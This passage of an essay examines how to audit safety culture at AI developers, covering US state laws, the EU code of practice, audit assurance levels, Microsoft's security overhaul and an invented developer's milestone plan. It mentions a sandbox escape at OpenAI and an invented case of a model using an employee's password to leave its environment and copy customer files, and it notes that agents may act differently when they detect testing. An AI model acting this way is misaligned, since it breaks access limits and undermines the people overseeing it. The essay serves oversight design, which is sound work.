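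The employee rules in SB 53 and a similar Illinois law, SB 315, relate more closely to safety culture. According to the Future of Life Institute, both laws protect covered employees who tell the authorities about a violation of the law or about a specific and substantial danger to the public from a catastrophic risk. Both also require an anonymous internal reporting channel and monthly updates to the person who made the report. These updates address the problem at the chemical plant, where workers stopped reporting hazards because nobody answered. They could also give an auditor a dated record of what the company did about each concern, though a developer could send them every month without fixing anything.

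Many useful warnings would fall below the legal threshold. An OpenAI engineer who disagreed with the decision of 27 June might have struggled to argue that a sandbox escape posed a specific danger of catastrophe. For ordinary disagreements like this, employees depend on company policy and on how managers have treated others who objected.

Illinois also requires independent audits. Whether they cover safety culture will depend on what auditors have to examine. If auditors only have to compare a developer's conduct with its framework, the audits will have the same limits as Anthropic's reviews, except that the developer cannot cancel them. The institute's experts warned that laws like this will matter only if regulators enforce them strictly and do not let them become box-ticking exercises.

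### The European code

Of these arrangements, only the European Union's mentions risk culture by name. The EU's AI Act sets obligations for developers whose models pose "systemic risk", meaning that they could cause harm on a very large scale. The *Code of Practice for GPAI* (2025), which covers general-purpose AI, offers a way to meet these obligations. According to the European Commission, the code's chapter on safety and security concerns only the few companies with the most advanced models. In Measure 8.3, signatories commit to "promote a healthy risk culture", and the code gives seven examples of signs of one.

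| Indicator | Evidence a developer could offer | What it would show |
|---|---|---|
| Leaders set the tone, for example by explaining the framework to staff | A message from the chief executive | Very little, since it is an output |
| Staff can discuss and challenge decisions about risk | Decisions that changed after somebody objected | A good deal, if the examiner picks the decisions |
| Risk staff have suitable incentives and enough independence | Pay rules and reporting lines | Whether the structure supports objections |
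| Anonymous surveys find that staff are comfortable raising concerns and know how to | Survey results and response rates | Safety climate |
| Staff use internal channels, and the company acts on reports | A log of reports and what followed each one | The most, since it is an outcome |
| The company tells workers about its whistleblower policy every year | An email | Very little, since it is an output |
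| The company does not retaliate against people who inform the authorities | The later careers of people who did | A good deal, though there may be few cases |

This list is better than the criteria in either rating, and it includes measures that a company could fail. But the code presents the indicators as examples and joins them with "and/or". It sets no pass mark for the survey and does not define when a company has acted on a report "appropriately". A developer could send the message and the email and claim to have met the measure. If the regulator disagreed, it would have to argue about what "healthy" means, as Norway's petroleum regulator found with a similar rule.

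Other parts of the code deal with organizational structure. Under Measure 8.1, a developer can satisfy the code by giving a board committee oversight of systemic risk and making a senior executive responsible for monitoring it, provided that executive does not also run research or products. Someone must also assure the board that these arrangements work, with help from internal audit and, "as appropriate", from outsiders. Employees could take warnings to the people in these posts, and an auditor can check that the posts exist.

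Developers do not have to sign the code. The *Overview of the Code of Practice* (artificialintelligenceact.eu, 2025) explains that they can show in other ways that they comply with the law. The AI Act binds them either way, and since 2 August 2026 the Commission has been able to request information, demand access to models and order recalls. The commitment to promote a healthy risk culture is therefore firmest for developers that chose to rely on the code.

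The code's rules on incidents are more precise but cover less of the organisation. A developer must report a serious cybersecurity breach within five days of becoming aware that its model was involved. If that rule had applied to the Hugging Face breach from the day OpenAI found the evidence, the report would have been due by 25 July. The deadline gives a company no incentive to discover its involvement sooner. The first report need not explain the root cause. That analysis can come in later reports, the last of which is due within 60 days after the incident is resolved. The code describes the analysis in terms of the model's outputs and the safeguards that failed, and does not require an explanation of why employees let a test continue.

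Another rule, Measure 10.1, could help answer that question. It requires developers that sign to keep track of the "key decisions" in how they assess and reduce systemic risk, and to show them to the EU's AI Office on request. Developers may wait until the office asks before compiling these records in one place, which gives them time to tidy them. Even so, the office could choose which decision to examine. It could ask for every occasion in the past year when monitoring staff considered stopping a test, and what they decided, although the developer might reply that a choice by on-call staff was not a key decision.

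## What would a milestone-based culture audit of an AI developer contain?

An audit of an AI developer's culture would require the developer to give outsiders more access than developers have so far allowed, and to adopt a plan with milestones it could fail to meet. A group of researchers has proposed rules for the access. The nearest precedent for the plan in the software industry is Microsoft's security overhaul, which the company expanded in 2024 after a US review board called its security culture inadequate.

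### How much an auditor could see

*Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) argues that outside experts should use non-public information to check developers' safety and security claims and judge their practices. It recommends that auditors examine the whole company instead of a single model. A favourable finding about a public chatbot can be accurate and still mislead if the company is running a riskier model internally. The paper also found that, up to December 2025, outside assessors mostly tested models' capabilities and paid little attention to safety culture.

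They describe four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which differ in how confident an auditor can be in the conclusions.

| Level | Time and access | What an auditor could learn about culture | What an auditor would miss | Rough cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1, limited | Weeks to a few months; company statements, an organisation chart and interviews with key staff | Glaring gaps in policies and documents | Gaps between documents and practice | US$300,000 to 600,000 |
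| AAL-2, moderate | Several months; decision records, escalation logs and interviews across the company | Gaps between policy and practice in the areas examined | Problems elsewhere, and lasting concealment | US$1 million or more |
| AAL-3, high | Several years; any record, all relevant staff, and internal messages about safety | How people make major decisions, as they make them | Extremely sophisticated deception | Several million dollars a year |
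| AAL-4, very high | Continuous; several independent teams and unannounced inspections | Deliberate deception, even on a fairly small scale | Completely new methods of evasion | Several million dollars a year |

Brundage and colleagues recommend AAL-1 as the minimum and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the most advanced developers. In January 2026, they expected AAL-2 to become feasible by mid-year with some investment, and AAL-3 possibly in early 2027.

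A culture audit needs at least AAL-2, because at AAL-1 the auditor mostly takes the company's word. Even AAL-2 may be too shallow, because Brundage and colleagues include internal messages and a full assessment of safety culture only at AAL-3. If a team leader talks an engineer out of filing a warning, the only trace may be a message between them, and an auditor who sees only the escalation log will conclude that there was no warning.

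The levels describe how well an auditor can examine a company, but they don't set a baseline or target for it, so an AAL-3 audit could establish with high confidence that a company's culture is very poor. The cost figures are rough estimates. Several contributors work for organisations that test or certify AI systems and would benefit from a larger market for audits.

### Microsoft's overhaul

In May and June 2023, hackers linked to China used a digital signing key stolen from Microsoft to break into the email accounts of more than 500 people and 22 organisations. Microsoft had created the key in 2016 and meant to retire it in March 2021. According to the Cyber Safety Review Board's *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024), the company stopped replacing such keys by hand after a large outage in 2021 and did not prioritise automating the process. The board, a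 panel from the US government and private industry, concluded that Microsoft's security culture was "inadequate" and needed an overhaul.

The Cyber Safety Review Board based this conclusion partly on Microsoft's decisions. Other cloud companies had controls that Microsoft lacked, so the technology existed and Microsoft had given it a lower priority. Microsoft also told the Board in November 2023 that its public explanation of the theft was inaccurate, but did not correct it until March 2024. In 2002 Bill Gates had told all staff to choose security over new features, and the Board found that the company had since drifted from this.

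It recommended that Microsoft publish a plan with specific timelines, hold leaders accountable for it, and consider putting new features second until security had substantially improved. Microsoft responded by expanding its Secure Future Initiative. *Security above all else* (2024) lists targets in six areas, many of them at 100 per cent, such as protecting every user account with a login that resists phishing. Part of senior leaders' pay would depend on progress, and security would count in hiring. Executives would review progress every week and the board of directors every quarter. However, the announcement gives no dates for meeting the targets and names no independent reviewer.

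Fortune (2024) reports that the chief executive, Satya Nadella, also took a pay cut, receiving a cash incentive of US$5.2 million instead of US$10.66 million. He had asked for the reduction, and the directors had to depart from their usual performance measures to grant it. Under those measures alone he would have received the full amount, so the bonus formula did not penalise poor security enough.

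Microsoft has published regular progress reports. In April 2025, *Securing our future* (2025) reported the effort devoted as the equivalent of 34,000 engineers working full-time for 11 months. By July 2026, the strengthened login protected 99.97 per cent of combinations of users and devices, and more than 99 per cent of full-time employees had completed mandatory training, according to *Securing our future* (2026). The *July 2026 SFI progress report* (2026) says that three objectives had reached their target, three were nearly complete and 12 had made significant progress. If Microsoft still had the 28 objectives it reported in November 2025, that summary leaves out ten.

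These figures measure Microsoft's technical protection more than its culture. Microsoft's *Operationalizing security* reports that engineers' sentiment about security had risen by nine points since early 2024, but it omits the score, the questions and the response rate. It describes checks on the published figures as internal. An auditor could better test the culture by finding the occasions since 2024 when replacing a key or fixing a security weakness risked another outage, and checking what managers chose.

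Critics doubted Microsoft's priorities. Thurrott's *Microsoft Delivers an SFI Progress Report* points out that the company did not halt development of its main software platforms, as it had during its 2002 security drive. SecurityWeek criticised Microsoft for using its own security problems to sell customers more expensive protection. The US State Department discovered the 2023 break-in partly from logs that it could see only because it had bought a premium licence. An auditor should look first at the places these two criticisms identify, where security would cost Microsoft revenue, though neither criticism proves that the overhaul failed.

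### An illustrative plan

Fernhill is an invented AI developer with 150 safety staff, and all figures for it below are also invented. An engineer there notices that a model in training is using an employee's password to reach files outside its closed environment. She tells her team leader, who records this as a configuration fault because a release is due in three weeks. The research director could have stopped the training run, but he hears about the problem 11 days later from a customer whose files the model copied.

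An inquiry finds that most staff at Fernhill did not know who could stop a run, and that team leaders lost part of their bonus when a release was late. The board adopts four objectives for the next 24 months.

| Board objective | Outcome measure | Baseline | Milestones | Evidence | Consequence of a miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings reach someone who can stop a run | Share of serious warnings that reach such a person within four hours | 14 of 40 (35%) | Month 12: 70%. Month 24: 90%, with a written reason whenever a run continued | Alerts and messages that the reviewer selects | Fernhill starts no large training run until the reviewer confirms a repair |
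| Release dates yield to unfinished tests | Release decisions that bypass a required test | 6 of 20 (30%) | Month 12: at most 2 of 20. Month 24: none of 20 | Times of test results and approvals, for internal and public releases | The reviewer must confirm that tests are complete before each release in the next year |
| Fernhill reports incidents promptly | Share reported to the board and the people affected within 72 hours of the first alert | 6 of 30 (20%) | Month 12: 60%. Month 24: 90% | System logs compared with the notices sent | Executives lose a quarter of their bonus, and the reviewer publishes the delays |
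| Safety staff can disagree without penalty | Share who say they can, and the share of objectors who leave within a year | 52% say they can; 7 of 20 objectors left (35%), against 15% of similar colleagues | Month 12: 60% say they can. Month 24: 70%, with a response rate of at least 80% and no unexplained gap in departures | An outside survey, pay and leaving records, and interviews with leavers | An outside panel reviews every dismissal, pay cut and transfer of safety staff |

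The reviewer spends the first three months reconstructing the baseline from the year before the incident. By month 6, Fernhill must have someone on every shift who can stop a run without asking permission. The reviewer then has ordinary employees raise ten realistic test warnings, and all ten must reach that person. The project office closes at month 15, so the final results for warnings and incident reports cover nine months without it. Fernhill pays at the start for the reviewer to return at month 36.

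Several details stop Fernhill from meeting the milestones too easily. The reviewer looks for warnings in alerts and messages because the official register would omit the warning that the team leader recorded as a configuration fault. Two of the reviewer's staff separately decide which warnings were serious, using rules they wrote before the plan began. For incidents, time is measured from the first alert, so Fernhill gains nothing by delaying confirmation of what happened. Early reports will sometimes be wrong, and Fernhill must correct them within 72 hours of learning of the error, whereas Microsoft took months to make such a correction.

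Fernhill could also avoid bypassing tests by requiring fewer of them. The reviewer therefore counts the removal of a test as a bypass unless the board approved and published the change before anyone set the release date. The reviewer should also check how often a release date moved. If 20 releases all went out on schedule with every test complete, the staff may have planned well, or they may have called unfinished tests complete. To find out, the reviewer can repeat a few of the tests, as Brundage and colleagues propose at AAL-2.

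### What 20 clean decisions prove

Suppose that the reviewer finds no bypass in the second year's 20 release decisions. If each decision carries the same independent chance *p* of a bypass, the highest rate still compatible with that result at 95 per cent confidence is:

(1 − *p*)^20 = 0.05, so *p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/20) = 0.139, or about 14 per cent

Fernhill's underlying rate of bypassing a required test could still be roughly one release in seven. The result does show improvement, because at the old rate of 30 per cent the chance of 20 clean decisions would be less than one in 1,000. To show that the rate was below 5 per cent, the reviewer would need 59 clean decisions, about three years of releases at Fernhill.

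This assumes that the reviewer saw every decision. If Fernhill made 40 decisions and the reviewer checked 20 at random and found no bypasses, there could still plausibly be as many as four among the 40.

The result is weaker still if most releases were under no pressure. If tests were running late in only five of the 20, the other 15 provide almost no evidence about culture, since nobody had a reason to skip anything. With five clean decisions, the upper limit is 45 per cent. The reviewer should therefore report how often tests ran late and how often the date then moved, and should examine every release that came just after a competitor's.

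Smaller decisions are more common. On-call staff might decide 300 times a year whether to pause a run after an alert. If the reviewer judged all 300 decisions sound, the upper limit on the rate of bad decisions would be about 1 per cent. But a team that handles routine alerts well may still give in to pressure when a major launch is at stake, so reviewing these decisions cannot replace reviewing the release decisions.

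### Models that change faster than the plan

A developer may train several generations of models during a 24-month plan. Brundage and colleagues warn that some audit findings could become misleading within days or weeks. They suggest examining slow-moving matters such as safety culture once or twice a year, adding reviews after major releases or incidents, and using software to monitor whatever changes daily. Microsoft likewise writes that threats are evolving faster than traditional planning cycles.

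Fernhill's plan handles this by specifying what people must do while leaving open which dangers they must test for. "Release dates yield to unfinished tests" still applies if a new model needs tests that nobody had imagined in month 1. But more tests create more conflicts with release dates. If each test has an independent 2 per cent chance of running late, the chance that at least one is late is 18 per cent with ten tests and 45 per cent with 30. Bypasses might then rise because the conflict arises more often, even if managers are as willing to wait as before. The board should keep the target unchanged and use the reviewer's figures for late tests to explain the rise.

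Some limits will have to become stricter as models become able to do more damage in an afternoon. Four hours may be a reasonable time for a warning to reach the right person today but far too long then. If Fernhill cuts the limit to 30 minutes in month 14, the reviewer should report results against both limits so that readers can still compare the results with the baseline.

Culture may take longer to change than the models do. If Fernhill needs the three to five years that Finkelstein estimated for Crown, it will train its next few models while much of its old culture remains. In the meantime, it needs protections that do not depend on anyone's attitude, such as software that halts a run when a model uses an employee's password.

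### Secret decisions

Fernhill has good reason to keep some information from outsiders, since a leak of its models or methods could help a competitor or a criminal. Brundage and colleagues suggest that auditors borrow methods from other fields, such as reading sensitive papers on the company's premises, using monitored computers, or dividing the work so that few people see everything. The auditor can then give directors the full report and publish a shorter one. This protects the secrets, but the public still has to trust the auditor's account.

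The reviewer also needs a way to find decisions that Fernhill has not listed. Training a large model uses a lot of computing power, so the reviewer can compare the list of training runs with the company's records of chip use. If the chips ran for 10 million hours and the listed runs account for 8 million, Fernhill has to explain the other 2 million. This check makes it difficult to hide a whole model, though it would not reveal a decision made in a private conversation.

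Brundage and colleagues say that when a company refuses access without a good reason, auditors should draw an adverse inference, as financial auditors do. If Fernhill did not let the reviewer examine a release decision, that decision would count as a bypass, because otherwise the company could improve its results by withholding its worst decisions.

### Employees with shares

Many employees of AI developers own shares in the company, and a warning that delays a release could make them poorer. The direct loss may be modest. An engineer might hold shares worth US$2 million and forfeit half of them if she left. A delay that cut the company's value by 1 per cent would cost her US$20,000. If her manager dismissed her for causing the delay, she would lose US$1 million.

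The reviewer should therefore read the terms that apply when employees leave before interpreting the survey results. Fernhill could promise that anyone it dismisses within a year of a recorded objection will keep their unvested shares until the outside panel has reviewed the case. It could also pay the people who can stop a run mostly in cash.

Shares also affect the survey, because employees who expect to sell soon have a reason to give favourable answers if Fernhill will publish the results. The survey should therefore not take place just before a share sale. Ownership may also encourage caution, because a catastrophe could make the shares worthless. But the benefit of an early release is immediate and the catastrophe may never happen, so the reviewer should not assume that this caution offsets the pressure to release early.

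### When AI agents do the work

AI agents increasingly write code, run tests and watch for problems. If an agent at Fernhill raises the alarm, the usual question of whether a junior employee dares to speak up does not arise. The relevant people are those who decide what the agent reports, which staff receive its alerts and how often those staff may ignore them. If an agent sends 500 alerts a day to one engineer, the engineer may read very few of them.

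The reviewer could test an agent on many more decisions than a person, for example by giving it 1,000 simulated releases, each with an unfinished test, and counting how many it approved. If it approved none, the upper limit on its rate of bad approvals would be about 0.3 per cent, far lower than 20 human decisions could establish. The figure applies only to that version of the agent with those instructions, and only if the agent behaves in real releases as it does in simulated ones, which it may not do if it can detect that it is being tested.

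Agents also make it easier to comply only on paper. One could produce hundreds of polished closure files overnight, so a complete file would be even weaker evidence of change than it was at Crown.

The reviewer can use agents as well. Microsoft built a multi-agent AI system to look for weaknesses in its cloud services, and reports that its engineers confirmed more than 90 per cent of the findings. This suggests that the system raises few false alarms, but does not show how many weaknesses it misses. If an agent searched Fernhill's messages for unreported warnings, the reviewer would need to check for both false alarms and missed warnings. For the latter, the reviewer could read a random sample of the messages the agent did not flag.

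### No licence to withhold

Unlike Crown or the owner of Millstone, an AI developer generally doesn't need a licence for its main work, so most of the consequences in Fernhill's plan are promises by its own board. The directors could waive them when a competitor releases a better model. Microsoft was in a similar position because the Review Board made recommendations and the company decided how to respond.

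Fernhill can make its promises harder to break by giving others contractual rights. It could let large customers leave without penalty if the board waives a consequence. It could also pay the reviewer's whole fee into a trust at the start, so that it cannot end the review by withholding money, and let the reviewer publish the results without permission. As at Millstone, the reviewer should accept no other work from the company for a year afterwards. Brundage and colleagues hope that insurers and government purchasers will also demand audits. Such pressure works best on a developer that needs those customers, because one with plenty of others may accept losing them.

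Only a government could provide leverage like the NRC's. *International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a treaty covering models trained with more than a set amount of computing power. Audits would cover models, information security and governance, and national AI safety institutes could pause development if the risks were unacceptable. Under such a treaty, a missed milestone at Fernhill could delay its next model even if its directors objected. More would also depend on the audit's judgements about culture, and a government would need better evidence than 20 clean decisions to stop a company for long. Competing countries would have to agree to the treaty, so Fernhill cannot design its plan around one.

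### Does this take people away from technical safety?

Researchers at Fernhill might object that a culture audit would waste scarce talent. Interviewing developers doesn't make a model safe, they might say, and the people who understand the company's tests well enough to explain them to a reviewer should be improving them instead. The company could spend the same money on stronger containment, which would work however its managers behaved.

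The audit need not take much staff time. If three of the 150 safety staff worked on it full-time and 60 employees each gave it six hours, it would take up about 2 per cent of the safety team's capacity. Fernhill can reduce this by using records its systems already produce and by cancelling culture workshops that nobody can connect to one of the four objectives. Diverting those three people would still matter if they were the company's best experts on containment, so the board should hire others to collect the evidence.

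Whether the audit is worth 2 per cent depends on why the company's safety measures fail. If nobody knows how to build a reliable test for a dangerous capability, the audit will not help and researchers should have the time instead. But sometimes measures fail because people know enough and do not act. Other cloud companies already had controls that Microsoft lacked, and OpenAI's staff had traced the alert of 27 June before they let the test continue.

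Fernhill's incident was of this kind, because the engineer saw the problem but the team leader recorded it as something else. There is no evidence yet from any AI developer that a culture audit prevents such failures, so the company should start with the parts that take the least work, which are tracing warnings and checking release times. Both rely mostly on existing logs and address the causes that the inquiry found. If both measures show after a year that warnings reach the right person and that release dates move when tests are late, the board can reduce the reviewer's visits and return the staff to technical work.
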